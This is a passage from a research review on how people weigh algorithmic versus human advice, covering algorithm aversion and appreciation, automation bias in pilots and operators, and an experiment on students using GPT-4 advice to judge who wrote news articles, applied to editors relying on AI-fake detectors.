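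Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the opposite in *Algorithm appreciation*. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph. All then saw the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off the truth. Some read that it was the average estimate of earlier participants, and others that an algorithm had calculated it from those estimates. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm was an average. People gave the advice a weight of 0.45 when it was labelled as the algorithm's and 0.30 when it was labelled as other people's. The algorithm label also led to higher weights among 215 people predicting the chart positions of songs (0.37 against 0.21) and 286 people predicting how attractive and funny one stranger would find another (0.38 against 0.26).

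Specialists did not predict this result. Logg and colleagues described the matchmaking experiment to 119 researchers, recruited mainly through the mailing list of the Society for Judgment and Decision Making, and offered them a bonus for accurate predictions. On average, the researchers expected people to give the advice 0.14 more weight when it was labeled as human than when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm.

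Participants showed algorithm appreciation but still gave the algorithm too little weight. In a further experiment with 671 people, the human advice came from one randomly chosen person and the algorithm's advice was based on 314 people. Participants gave the algorithm's advice a weight of 0.34 and the person's advice 0.24. Under the formula for the ideal weight, another individual's advice should get 0.5 and the average of 314 people nearly 1, provided that the group has no shared bias. Participants therefore fell short of the ideal by 0.26 with the person and by 0.66 with the algorithm.

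Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, tested how difficulty affects reliance on advice in three experiments with 1,500 people, who estimated how many people were in a photograph of a crowd. The advice came either from "an algorithm trained on 5000 images" or from the average guess of 5,000 other people. In the first experiment, where the advice was always the true number, the algorithm label added about 0.11 to the weight participants gave the advice on easy pictures and a further 0.04 on hard ones. In the second, each participant saw both labels, and the algorithm had a clear advantage only on hard pictures. Logg and colleagues had found no link between difficulty and reliance in their first experiment, but they only asked people how hard the task felt, while Bogert and colleagues varied the difficulty by choosing easy and hard pictures.

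The third experiment included bad advice, which was always double the true number. Participants gave it less weight than good advice, whether it was labeled as coming from an algorithm or a crowd, but the drop in weight was larger for the algorithm, at about 0.14 compared with 0.11 for the crowd.

In *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment*, van Gerwen, Papotti and colleagues (2026) had 57 master's students in computer science read eight reports from the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre, each ending with a recommendation attributed to either a human expert or an AI algorithm. Students disagreed more often with recommendations they thought came from AI, although they rated the two sources as equally biased. Training in machine learning made no difference. The sample is small, and the researchers present the study as a first probe, but the preference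 for human advice is consistent with Önkal and colleagues' 2009 result. Both studies compared software with a human expert.

### Choosing an adviser after seeing mistakes

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had participants commit to either a statistical model or a human forecaster before making a set of paid forecasts. In three of the five studies, the task was to use application data to predict how well business students had done on their course. In the other two, it was to rank American states by the number of departing airline passengers. The human forecaster was the participant in most of the studies and another person in one.

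Before choosing, some participants went through 10 or 15 practice cases in which they saw the model's forecasts with the true results. Others saw their own forecasts with the results, both sets of forecasts with the results, or neither. The model's forecasts were more accurate than people's in every study. People's errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's for the students and 90% to 97% larger for the states.

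In all four studies that varied whether participants saw the model's forecasts, those who saw them were less likely to choose the model. Across the five studies, 741 people saw the model and the human side by side, and 83% of them saw the model do better. They were nevertheless among the least likely to choose it. When the researchers counted only people who had seen the model do better, the drop was still clear in three of the four studies but not statistically reliable in the other. They had also seen weaker results in some earlier, similar studies, so they repeated that fourth study with 1,036 people and found the effect again.

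The confidence ratings suggest that people's choices changed partly because they lost confidence in the model. In the first study, people who had seen no forecasts rated their confidence in the model at 3.0 out of 5 and in themselves at 2.7. After seeing the model's errors, confidence in the model fell to 2.5. Seeing their own larger errors lowered people's confidence in themselves only slightly, and not reliably. Lower confidence in the model did not explain the whole change in choices. Most people who were equally confident in both chose the human.

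Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) then looked for a remedy in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*. They had 288 people predict high-school students' results on a mathematics test and choose whether to use a model that they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 73% when they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts. Those with the 10-percentile limit changed the forecasts by only 4.7 percentiles on average, and they made smaller errors than the group that had to accept the forecasts unchanged or not use the model.

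The amount of adjustment the researchers allowed made little difference, so people seem to want some say in the result rather than a particular amount of control. Their preference for forecasts they can adjust may not be specific to algorithms, because in a supplementary study people also preferred another participant's forecasts when they could adjust them.

An editor who can overrule a detector has all the control these participants wanted. But in the experiment, the adviser forecast better than the participants did, and there was a limit on how much they could worsen its forecasts. An editor can only accept or reject a yes-or-no verdict, so no such limit applies.

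### Why the findings conflict

The experiments differ in several ways at once, as the table shows.

| Source | Human alternative | What participants knew about the algorithm's accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Önkal and colleagues | An expert | It was of good quality | More weight for the expert |
| Logg and colleagues | Other participants | Nothing specific | 0.10 to 0.16 more weight for the algorithm |
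| Logg and colleagues | One other participant | Nothing specific | 88% chose the algorithm |
| Logg and colleagues | The participant | Nothing specific | 66% chose the algorithm |
| Bogert and colleagues | Average of 5,000 people | Nothing specific | More weight for the algorithm, especially on hard items |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, 2015 | The participant or one other person | Some saw its errors | Seeing errors made people less likely to choose the algorithm |
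| Dietvorst and colleagues, 2016 | The participant | Its average error | 32% chose a fixed algorithm, about 75% an adjustable one |

These findings conflict less than they appear to. Logg and colleagues point out that, before they saw any errors, participants in the 2015 studies either preferred the algorithm or were indifferent. Later writers often cited those studies as proof of a general dislike of algorithms, which the studies did not show. Definitions of algorithm aversion also vary. In *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* (2023), Filiz, Judek and colleagues collected more than 20 from the literature. Some authors count any preference for a person as aversion, while others require that people know the algorithm is better and still avoid it. A patient who trusts a doctor over a program because they reasonably believe the doctor knows more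 would be averse only under the first definition.

Whether people choose an algorithm's advice depends heavily on the human alternative. Logg and colleagues used one task and changed only that alternative. People chose the algorithm over another participant 88% of the time and over themselves 66% of the time. They were equally confident in the algorithm in both cases, but more confident in themselves than in the other participant. Some apparent distrust of software is therefore a preference for one's own judgment, which would also lead people to discount another person's advice. Studies that used experts probably found a preference for people because an expert is a stronger alternative than a stranger or a crowd.

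Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019) ran online experiments with over 1,400 people and field studies with over 56,000, and found that people trust algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective. Describing a task as more objective raised their trust. Logg and colleagues, however, found that people relied more on advice from an algorithm than from other people even when predicting romantic attraction. The human advice in that experiment was the average of 48 strangers, a source few people would consult about a date.

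Boston University's *Algorithm Appreciation*, a summary of Logg and colleagues' article, reports another explanation, Castelo and colleagues' suggestion that participants in Logg's experiments were deciding for other people, while participants in studies of aversion were deciding for themselves. This does not fit the studies well, because guessing a man's weight is not a decision on anyone's behalf, and predicting how other students performed, the task in three of the 2015 studies, is no more personal than matchmaking.

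High stakes seem to push people towards human advisers. Filiz and colleagues offered each participant one of six services, to be carried out by either an algorithm or human experts. Participants knew that the algorithm succeeded 70% of the time and the experts 60%. They earned €4 if the service succeeded, so choosing the experts cut their expected pay from €2.80 to €2.40. People chose the experts more often when the service was serious (driving, reading medical scans or assessing criminal files) than when it was trivial (matchmaking, choosing recipes or forecasting the weather). The payment was the same for all six services, so the difference in stakes was hypothetical. The services also differ in ways other than seriousness, and six are too few to isolate its effect. But two of the three trivial services are matters of taste, for which Castelo and colleagues' finding would predict more aversion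 to algorithms, not less.

Professionals differ from the public, and from one another, in how they weigh advice. Logg and colleagues gave 301 online participants and 70 American national security professionals the same four questions, three of them forecasts, such as whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union by a given date. The online participants gave more weight to the algorithm than to other people. The professionals gave little weight to either, so their forecasts were less accurate than the public's when the advice came from the algorithm. The general practitioners in Pálfi and colleagues' experiment gave a risk calculator as much weight as their own judgment. They faced a familiar task with an established tool, whereas the security professionals had only a label identifying the source of the advice.

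### Whether people use advice, and then how far

An average weight of 0.39 does not mean that the typical person moves 39% of the way. People often either keep their first answer or adopt the advice outright. Vodrahalli and colleagues therefore split the process in two. A person decides whether to use the advice at all, which they call activation, and then decides how far to move, which they call integration. The average weight is the product:

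average weight = share of answers that change × average weight among changed answers

Suppose that people who change their answers move 80% of the way toward the advice. If 46% of answers change, the average weight on advice is 0.37, and if 52% change, it is 0.42. A label could therefore raise the average by leading people to change more of their answers, even if they move no further when they do.

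The researchers recruited more than 1,100 online workers. In the main experiments, 436 Americans each judged 32 items of one of four kinds, marking each answer on a scale between two options. They then saw advice with an icon of a person or a computer. In both cases the advice came from the same earlier human answers, and the researchers described both sources as 80% accurate. An answer counted as changed if it moved by more than 3.5% of the scale.

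| Task | Source that participants thought better | Changed after human advice | Changed after AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dating a painting to an art period | AI | 46.0% | 52.3% |
| Recognising a city from a photograph | AI | 48.2% | 54.5% |
| Guessing a person's income level | AI | 41.8% | 47.5% |
| Recognising sarcasm in an online post | People | 39.8% | 34.0% |

People used advice more often when it came from the source they believed was better at the task. When people changed their answers, the researchers found no significant difference between sources in how far they moved. In their statistical model, a one-standard-deviation increase in belief in the adviser raised the odds of using the advice by about 28% but had no detectable effect on how far people moved their answers.

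Many of the experimental results can be explained by people using software for tasks they think suit it, such as counting or estimating weight, and relying on other people where they expect human judgement to be better. Seeing an algorithm fail lowers their confidence in it, so they stop using it. Comparing the algorithm with an expert instead of a stranger raises their confidence in the human advice.

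This explanation has weak points. When the researchers told other participants that the advice was 65% accurate, the link between belief and use vanished, and at 95% it appeared to reverse. The link was about as strong in the British sample as in the American one, but weaker and not statistically reliable in the Asian sample. Finding no difference in how far people move toward the advice also does not prove that none exists. Belief cannot fully explain people's choices either, because in the 2015 experiments most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human.

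The researchers also asked 37 dermatologists whether they would biopsy skin lesions shown in photographs, with advice from a real image classifier that was right 83% of the time. The doctors changed 29.7% of their answers when they thought the advice came from AI and 29.8% when they thought it came from a person. Their accuracy rose from about 68% to 74% in both cases. More experienced doctors used the advice less often, but experience had no clear effect on how far their answers shifted. The researchers acknowledge that an anonymous human adviser is an odd stand-in for a colleague, so the experiment provides little evidence about how a dermatologist would weigh the same advice from someone they knew.

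### Predictions for judgements of authenticity

Whether a camera took a photograph is a question with a right answer, like how many people are in a crowd. In Bailey and colleagues' data, people moved 35% of the way towards advice on such questions when they knew nothing special about the adviser, and 55% on subjective or uncertain ones. Judging by the label experiments, they will probably move further for software than for an unknown person. On this evidence, an editor who has never seen a detector fail will probably give it more weight than a stranger's opinion, but less than a good detector deserves.

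The prediction depends on what is being judged. Judging whether a speaker is sincere, or whether an essay sounds like the student who handed it in, is closer to recognising sarcasm, the one task in Vodrahalli and colleagues' study for which people preferred human advice. A teacher may therefore distrust a detector on a pupil's essay but accept its verdict on a pupil's photograph, regardless of how accurate it is on each. People may also weigh advice from an expert, such as a trusted picture editor, differently from advice from a crowd of strangers.

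The laboratory results don't show whether giving software more weight is a good thing, because the advice in these experiments was usually more accurate than the participants' own judgments. It was almost exactly right in Logg and colleagues' weight task and exactly right in Bogert and colleagues' first two experiments, so moving further towards it almost necessarily improved accuracy. Giving more weight to a detector that does no better than chance, like the video detectors in Pehlivanoglu and colleagues' study, would not make people more accurate.

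None of these advisers was a chatbot. Most were presented only as a label or a number, and a detector's score is also just a number. A chatbot that lists the flaws it found in an image gives reasons for its verdict. If people discount advice because they cannot see the reasons behind it, they should give the chatbot's verdict more weight than the score, perhaps even when the reasons are wrong.

The largest difference is feedback. Participants in the 2015 studies lost confidence because they saw the model's errors beside the true results. Editors rarely see such comparisons, so their early trust in a detector can last for years. The few errors they learn of are probably a biased selection. A photographer may complain when the paper rejects a genuine picture, but someone whose fake got past the detector has good reason to keep quiet. Editors would then hear more about false alarms than about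 missed fakes, and might come to distrust the detector when it flags a picture but still trust it when it passes one.

Without feedback, people can still judge an adviser by how often it agrees with them, but this is a poor test when they are barely better than chance. Suppose an editor who is right 55% of the time uses a detector whose errors are independent of the editor's. A detector that is right 90% of the time will agree with the editor on 54% of items (0.55 × 0.9 + 0.45 × 0.1), and a detector that guesses will agree on 50%. The editor would need to compare judgments on roughly 600 items to distinguish that four-point gap from chance.

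*The Role of Decision Confidence in Advice-Taking and Trust Formation*, a 2021 study of advisers with and without feedback, found predictable distortions in trust when the judge's and the adviser's errors were correlated. A detector that shared all of an editor's mistakes would, like the editor, be right only 55% of the time, but it would look like the best detector available to an editor who never learned the truth, because the two would always agree.

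## Studies of people who work with automated aids and alarms

Pilots, air traffic controllers and power-plant operators used automated aids long before AI detectors existed. Their work differs from an advice experiment, in which participants usually judge each item alone first, have nothing else to do, and deal with the adviser only briefly. Operators may use the same aid for years, often under time pressure and while doing other jobs, and the events it should catch may be very rare. They may make no first judgement, because the aid exists to spare them that work. Psychologists who study operators therefore measure what they check, how fast they respond and what they miss, instead of how far advice moves an estimate. An editor whose software screens every incoming photograph is in much the same position as these operators.

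### Errors of omission and commission

Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA on a research programme with the psychologist Kathleen Mosier, distinguishes two errors that people make with automated aids. In an omission error, they miss a problem because the aid did not detect it. In a commission error, they follow a wrong instruction or warning from the aid, either without checking it or despite contradictory information. An editor makes an omission error by publishing a fake because the detector did not flag it, and a commission error by rejecting a genuine picture on a false alarm without calling the photographer.

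Skitka had 80 students fly eight short simulated flights. They kept a circle on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and pressed other buttons when any of four gauges entered a red zone. Half of the students also had an aid that announced these events and gave instructions for responding. Skitka told them that the aid could be wrong but that the map and gauges were always right. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

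Students with the aid missed 41% of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 3%. Aided students also followed an average of 3.9 of the six wrong instructions. Only one student followed none of them, and 23% followed all six. The aided group still did better overall.

| Events | Number | Correct with the aid | Correct without the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid was right | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
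| Aid was silent or wrong | 12 | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid raised accuracy by about 13 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by about 52 when it failed. At those rates, it would lower overall accuracy if it failed on more than about one event in five, assuming people did not become more careful.

The students thought the aid announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%, and they followed it anyway, so exaggerated trust does not explain their errors. Students who said the aid let them hand over responsibility made more errors of both kinds. The more often students thought it gave wrong instructions, the fewer errors they made, perhaps because distrust made them check, or because checking showed them the mistakes.

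Skitka next compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs, in which a co-pilot shared the monitoring while solving multiplication problems. The pairs did no better than the individuals. On average, people missed 1.9 of six unannounced events (omission errors) and followed 3.3 of six wrong instructions (commission errors). Telling students that they must verify every instruction or showing the word "Verify" beside each one made no reliable difference. Explaining the two kinds of error beforehand reduced commission errors from 3.8 to 2.6 but left omission errors unchanged. Skitka reports that automation bias also persisted among two-person crews of professional pilots in a companion study. Similarly, an editor and a colleague who both leave the screening to a detector may catch no more than one of them would alone.

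### Failing to look, or looking and discounting

People who follow a computer's wrong instruction may not have looked at the gauges, or they may have looked and trusted the computer more. To separate these explanations, Skitka showed people both sources and stated how reliable each one was. Seventy students imagined piloting an aircraft after a loud bang. The computer recommended shutting down one engine, while the gauges showed that the other was failing. Each student made 18 choices, with different stated reliabilities for the two sources.

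Scoring each choice as +1 for the computer and −1 for the gauges gave an average of 0.01. Students generally followed whichever source was more reliable, and showed no significant preference when the two were equally reliable. This suggests that students in the simulated flights had mostly failed to look at the gauges. The evidence is indirect, however, because the choices were imaginary and the students had just read how reliable each source was.

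In two similar experiments, about a car and a nuclear reactor, one source recommended action and the other recommended carrying on. People tended to follow whichever source recommended action, sometimes even when it was less reliable. With the car, they did so only where it was safe to pull over. With the reactor, the preference was stronger when failing to shut it down might release radiation. A detector's alarm also calls for action, unlike an all-clear. An editor who can easily do without a picture may therefore drop it when a weak detector flags it as fake, even if a more reliable colleague thinks it is real.

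### Compliance and all-clear reliance

In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer distinguishes compliance, which means acting on an alarm, from reliance, which means taking no precautions while the warning system is silent. This report calls the second all-clear reliance. A newsroom that investigates every picture its detector flags and still examines the unflagged ones shows high compliance and low all-clear reliance. The likelihood ratios imply that a sensible user would respond to false alarms mainly by complying less and to misses mainly by relying less.

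In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), 32 students tracked a moving target with a joystick while monitoring a gauge that was hard to read. The gauge left its safe range on 40 of the 80 trials. One group had no aid, and a second had a perfect alarm. The third group's alarm sounded on all 40 of those trials but also on 32 of the 40 normal ones. The fourth group's alarm never sounded on a normal trial but missed 32 of the 40 trials when the gauge left its safe range. The researchers told students which kind of error to expect.

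| Aid | Accepted correct alarms | Accepted correct silences | Accepted the aid's errors | Time to respond to a correct alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 96% | 93% | No errors | 0.41 seconds |
| Prone to false alarms | 93% | 92% | 35% | 1.69 seconds |
| Prone to misses | 100% | 82% | 5% | 0.37 seconds |

False alarms reduced students' compliance with alarms. Students still accepted most correct alarms but took four times as long to respond, probably because they checked the gauge first. Misses reduced reliance on all-clears but not compliance with alarms, since students responded to alarms from the miss-prone aid as quickly as to those from the perfect one.

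False alarms also made students rely less on the aid when it was silent. The aid that gave false alarms never missed a failure, so students could have ignored the gauge whenever the aid was silent. Yet before any alarm sounded, they tracked the target worse than students with a perfect aid or no aid at all, presumably because they kept checking the gauge. Dixon and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which frequent false alarms also drew people's attention to the raw data. Their own experiment was small, with about eight students in each group.

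One possible reason is that people notice false alarms more easily than misses, so false alarms damage trust in the whole system. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, made the two errors equally noticeable in a simulated drone task with 68 participants. Both kinds of error lowered trust ratings by similar amounts. Participants complied more with the aid prone to misses, and relied more on the aid prone to false alarms when it was silent. This fits Meyer's distinction, but Dixon and colleagues' two faulty aids differed in the same way, so the comparison does not show that false alarms leave people's reliance on an aid's silence intact.

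Editors probably hear more about false alarms than about missed fakes. If Dixon and colleagues' result holds in newsrooms, complaints about rejected pictures would make an editor trust the detector less when it passes a picture as well as when it flags one, even though false alarms don't show how many fakes it misses.

Other studies found different effects. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots complied less as false alerts became more common, but they did better on the task they were doing at the same time. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar records around 497 alerts about aircraft that might come too close to each other. Although 47% of the alerts were false, controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no slower or less likely to respond to true ones. The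 controllers often acted before the alert sounded, so their responses may reflect their own monitoring more than trust in the alerts.

People may also keep complying with useless warnings. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, students partly adjusted to how valid the warnings were, but still responded to those that carried no information. These were hardest to ignore when integrated with the information the students were judging. A detector that highlights suspicious regions on the photograph itself may be hard to ignore for the same reason.

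### Rare fakes and unchecked silences

Many alarms can be false when the events they warn of are rare, as in air traffic control. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that 313 of the 315 conflict alerts from a West African air traffic system over 11 months were false. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings in American en-route control were nuisances.

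When fakes are rare, checking the pictures a detector does not flag also takes a lot of time for each fake found. Suppose a newsroom receives 1,000 photographs, 20 of them synthetic. The example detector used earlier, which catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of authentic pictures, flags 18 fakes and 49 authentic pictures. If tracing a picture's origin takes ten minutes, checking all 67 flagged pictures takes about 11 hours, or 37 minutes for each fake found. Checking the other 933 takes about 156 hours and finds two fakes, or 78 hours for each.

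Few newsrooms would do that, so the editor learns about the detector's false alarms but not its misses. The newsroom would record 18 catches, 49 false alarms and no misses, and it would record no misses even if the detector caught only half the fakes. Spot checks help little, because an editor who checked 100 of the unflagged pictures at random would have about a one-in-five chance of finding at least one of the two missed fakes.

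Laboratory aids usually fail much more often than this. The faulty aids in Dixon and colleagues' experiment were wrong on 40% of trials, and students saw after every trial whether their own answer was right. They had far more reason to check the aid than an editor would, and they learned far more about its errors. People who use a detector for months without feedback probably check it less than participants in these experiments checked their aids.

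### Inattention or sensible delegation

Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, note that operators' "apparent over-reliance on automation" is a recognised source of bad outcomes. The word "apparent" is useful here because Fok and Weld object to judging reliance by its outcome.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, attribute such errors to how people allocate attention. Their review found that complacency, or insufficient monitoring of an automated system, occurs when several tasks compete for people's attention. On this account, people miss the aid's errors because they are attending to something else, and may not notice a gauge even if it is in view.

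The alternative is that people check an aid only when checking is worth the effort. It is worthwhile when

chance that the aid is wrong × cost of the error > cost of checking

By this rule, the editor who leaves 933 unflagged photographs unchecked may be acting sensibly, even though two of them are fakes. Both accounts predict that people check less when they are busy, because checking takes time they need for other work. Studies that vary only the workload therefore cannot distinguish between the two accounts.

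A better test of sensible delegation is whether people gain anything by checking less. In Skitka's first experiment, students with the aid tracked the target no better than students without it, and they found the session just as difficult. Neither measure showed that skipping the gauges saved effort for other work, which counts against sensible delegation, although a small benefit could have gone undetected. But Skitka describes no penalty for pressing a button needlessly, so students may have seen little point in checking the aid's instructions.

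If people delegated sensibly, they would stop checking when checking is pointless. But Dixon and colleagues' students appear to have kept watching the gauge while an aid that never missed a failure was silent. The sensible-delegation account also struggles to explain why people kept responding to uninformative warnings. Still, people adjusted in the right direction in both experiments, and in the scenarios they chose the more reliable source when they knew which it was. The evidence fits the view that people try to save effort sensibly but judge poorly when it is safe to do so.

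### Fingerprints and faces

Fingerprint examiners decide whether a mark came from a particular person's finger, which, like authenticity, is a question of origin. Many examiners resist using algorithms at all. Swofford and Champod (2021), in *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence*, describe reactions to statistical methods ranging from passive scepticism to outright opposition. They attribute part of the dispute to a belief that either the person or the algorithm must make the whole decision.

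Swofford and Champod propose six levels of algorithm use. At level 0, the examiner works without an algorithm. At levels 1 and 2, the examiner's opinion is the main basis for the conclusion, and the algorithm serves as a quality check afterwards. From level 3 the algorithm is the main basis, and at level 5 it is the only one. To support the use of algorithms, they cite a meta-analysis of 136 studies in which statistical predictions were on average about 10% more accurate than those of clinicians and other human judges. Those studies covered outcomes such as diagnoses, academic success and parole violations, so they do not show how an algorithm would compare with a trained examiner on fingerprints.

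Examiners already use software that searches fingerprint databases and returns a ranked list of candidates to compare with the mark. They can make both of Skitka's errors. An examiner who stops reading too early may miss the true match further down the list, which is an omission error. An examiner who accepts the top candidate because of its rank, when it only resembles the mark, makes a commission error. Larger databases are more likely to contain a stranger's print that closely resembles the mark, so a high rank in them is weaker evidence of a match.

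An officer who compares a traveller with a passport photograph after software has reported a match is in a similar position. In the simulated flights, though, the gauges were always right, so a glance at them would have revealed the aid's error. The officer has only their own judgement of the two faces, which may be less accurate than the software's, so using it to override the software could increase errors.

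### What carries over to someone using a detector

The same problem limits what these studies can predict about detectors. In *Bias in the Loop*, 2,784 people checked whether an AI had correctly extracted values from tables in companies' greenhouse-gas reports. They could accept each value or flag it as incorrect, and the table in front of them showed whether it was correct. A photograph seldom comes with such conclusive evidence of whether it is authentic. An editor can look for the original or call the photographer, but looking at the picture again may be little better than guessing.

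The studies apply most directly where a detector screens everything that arrives, as it might in a newsroom or on a platform. Staff there have other work, fakes are uncommon, and nobody closely checks items the detector passes. The main danger is omission errors, in which staff miss a fake because the detector did not flag it. In Skitka's experiment, neither a second person nor instructions to verify reduced these errors.

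Someone who pastes a single essay into a detector is already suspicious, so fakes are probably more common among the items they check than in a newsroom's inbox. They are also waiting for the answer, so they do not have to notice an alarm while busy with something else. Their main risk is accepting a wrong verdict. The scenario experiments suggest that they would weigh the detector sensibly against their own view if they knew how reliable each was, but casual users rarely know either figure.

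Casual users also lack an operator's experience with the system. The controllers who kept responding to true alerts despite many false ones had training and a continuous view of the traffic. A teacher who tries a detector on five essays has no comparable way to recognise a false alarm.

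## Experiments that compare AI and human advice about authenticity

Most of the experiments described so far asked people to guess weights, count crowds, predict results or watch gauges. Few researchers have compared how people use AI and human advice when judging authenticity. Fu and Hanaki (2024) did so at the University of Osaka in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*. They extended the experiment in 2025 and revised the paper in February 2026. Students estimated how much of a news article a person had written, then revised their answer after seeing an estimate from an AI model, another student or a linguist.

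### Estimating how much of an article a person wrote

In the main sessions, held in November 2023 and October 2024, 87 students each read 30 Japanese news articles of roughly 300 to 460 characters. Ten were human-written articles from Wikinews, ten were written entirely by GPT-2, an early language model, and ten began with human text that GPT-2 continued. For each article, students estimated the human-written share on a scale from 0 to 100, saw an adviser's estimate for ten seconds, and answered again. They could not use phones or the internet, and they saw no results until the end. Their pay depended on one randomly chosen answer and fell with the square of the error, so a miss of 20 points reduced it by 120 yen and a miss of 60 points reduced it by 1,080 yen.

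Forty-five students received advice from ChatGPT, using GPT-4. The researchers had collected 24 GPT-4 answers per article beforehand and showed each student one at random. The other 42 students saw the first estimate of another student in the same session. Logg and colleagues had put two labels on the same number, but Fu and Hanaki showed real advice from each source, so their groups saw different numbers as well as different labels.

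Fu and Hanaki's accuracy score is 100% minus the average miss in points. Always answering 50 would score 60.3%. The table includes three groups from 2025, discussed below. It also gives a rough ideal weight for each adviser, using the formula for two independent estimates with the average miss in place of the standard deviation.

| Adviser | Students | Adviser's accuracy | Rough ideal weight | Actual weight | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy after advice |
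|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2023–24 | 45 | 72.1% | 0.53 | 0.592 | 70.3% | 73.4% |
| Student in the same session, 2023–24 | 42 | 71.9% | 0.51 | 0.326 | 71.3% | 72.7% |
| Linguist, 2025 | 44 | 69.2% | 0.49 | 0.551 | 69.8% | 72.7% |
| GPT-4, 2025 | 42 | 72.2% | 0.56 | 0.505 | 68.7% | 71.9% |
| Student from an earlier session, 2025 | 47 | 71.6% | 0.53 | 0.322 | 69.9% | 72.0% |

Students in the main sessions gave GPT-4 nearly twice the weight they gave a peer, although the two kinds of advice were almost equally accurate. The peer advice consisted of other students' first answers, so the average adviser was about as accurate as the average student and should have received a weight near 0.5. Students gave their peers only 0.33, which is typical egocentric discounting.

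It is less clear that students gave GPT-4 too much weight. In a December 2024 version of the paper, Fu and Hanaki called the extra weight "over-reliance", but the weight of 0.59 was only 0.06 above the rough ideal. The ideal is also higher if the student's and adviser's errors are correlated, as they probably were here. When an article is entirely human-written, for instance, every wrong answer is too low. At a correlation of about 0.66, the ideal weight for GPT-4 would be 0.59, the same as the weight students gave it. Even at a correlation of 0.8, the ideal weight for a peer would be only 0.55, so students would still have given peers too little weight.

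### Whether GPT-4's advice was better

Fu and Hanaki conclude that AI improved students' performance mainly because its advice was better, but their figures for the main sessions do not support this. Students improved by 3.1 points with GPT-4 and by 1.4 points with peers, a difference of about 1.8 points. GPT-4's advice was only 0.24 points more accurate than peers'. In the paper's regressions, each extra point of accuracy is associated with about 0.42 points more improvement, so the better advice accounts for roughly 0.1 of the 1.8 points. With advice quality held constant, the GPT-4 group still improved by 1.7 points more than the peer group.

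The difference in weight explains the result better. On the 20 articles that were entirely human-written or entirely machine-written, the right answer lies at one end of the scale, so the student and the adviser always err in the same direction. Moving towards the advice then changes the student's accuracy in simple proportion:

improvement = weight of advice × (adviser's accuracy − own first accuracy)

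People who give advice more weight therefore gain more from good advice and lose more from bad advice. In the regressions, improvement rose by about 0.25 points for each extra point of accuracy in peers' advice and 0.53 points for each extra point in GPT-4's, close to the weights students gave that advice (0.33 and 0.59). Advice that was less than about 66% accurate tended to make their answers worse, especially when it came from GPT-4.

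The GPT-4 group's final answers were 73.4% accurate and the peer group's 72.7%, but the difference was not reliable in regressions that account for each student answering 30 times. The GPT-4 group's final answers were still more accurate than both their own first answers and the advice, so combining the two helped. Students also gave slightly more weight to more accurate advice, about 0.012 more for every ten percentage points of accuracy, although they never saw the right answers.

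GPT-4 might have given better advice if the researchers had asked it a different question. They told students that "authenticity" meant the share of the text a person had written, but they asked GPT-4 how real the news was, from "totally fake" to "totally real", without mentioning authorship. GPT-4 may therefore have been rating whether the story sounded true.

### Advice from linguists

The 2025 sessions, with 133 new students, had three purposes. One was to test whether students in the main sessions had discounted peers' advice for social reasons, because the advisers were sitting in the same room. Fu and Hanaki showed one group estimates from students who had taken part earlier. The weight on peer advice was almost the same as in the main sessions (0.322 compared with 0.326), so the advisers' presence does not explain the discounting.

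Another group saw estimates from 11 linguists at three Japanese universities. The students knew that each estimate came from a professor, assistant professor or lecturer in linguistics. The linguists were the least accurate advisers, at 69.2%, but the students gave their advice a weight of 0.551, far more than they gave advice from the more accurate peers. The linguists may have made less effort than the students, because the researchers paid only the students for accuracy. The students did not know that the linguists weren't paid for accuracy, so this cannot have affected how much weight they gave the advice.

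A third group of students repeated the GPT-4 condition in 2025 and gave its advice a weight of 0.505, down from 0.592 in 2023–24. The weight on linguists' advice fell between these two values. The comparison within 2025 is cleaner because both groups followed the same procedure, but linguists got only 0.046 more weight than GPT-4. In the regressions, the standard error on each group's difference from peers is between 0.04 and 0.05, so the order of the two is uncertain.

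The drop in the weight students gave GPT-4's advice also has more than one possible cause. The researchers had moved a questionnaire about AI from after the task to before it, which may have made students more guarded. Students' experience of AI had also changed, and their reported ChatGPT use rose from 1.2 days a week in 2023 to 3.0 in 2025. Fu and Hanaki favour this second explanation, but the weight rose between 2023 and 2024 before falling in 2025. Across all five groups, more frequent ChatGPT users gave its advice no more weight than less frequent users did.

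All the sessions used students from one university and articles partly written by GPT-2, whose text is much easier to recognise than current models' text. This probably limits how far the accuracy figures apply today. The preference for GPT-4 and linguists over peers may hold up better, because students gave advice about the same weight whether the text was human-written, machine-written or mixed.

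### Beliefs about the adviser and the two stages of using advice

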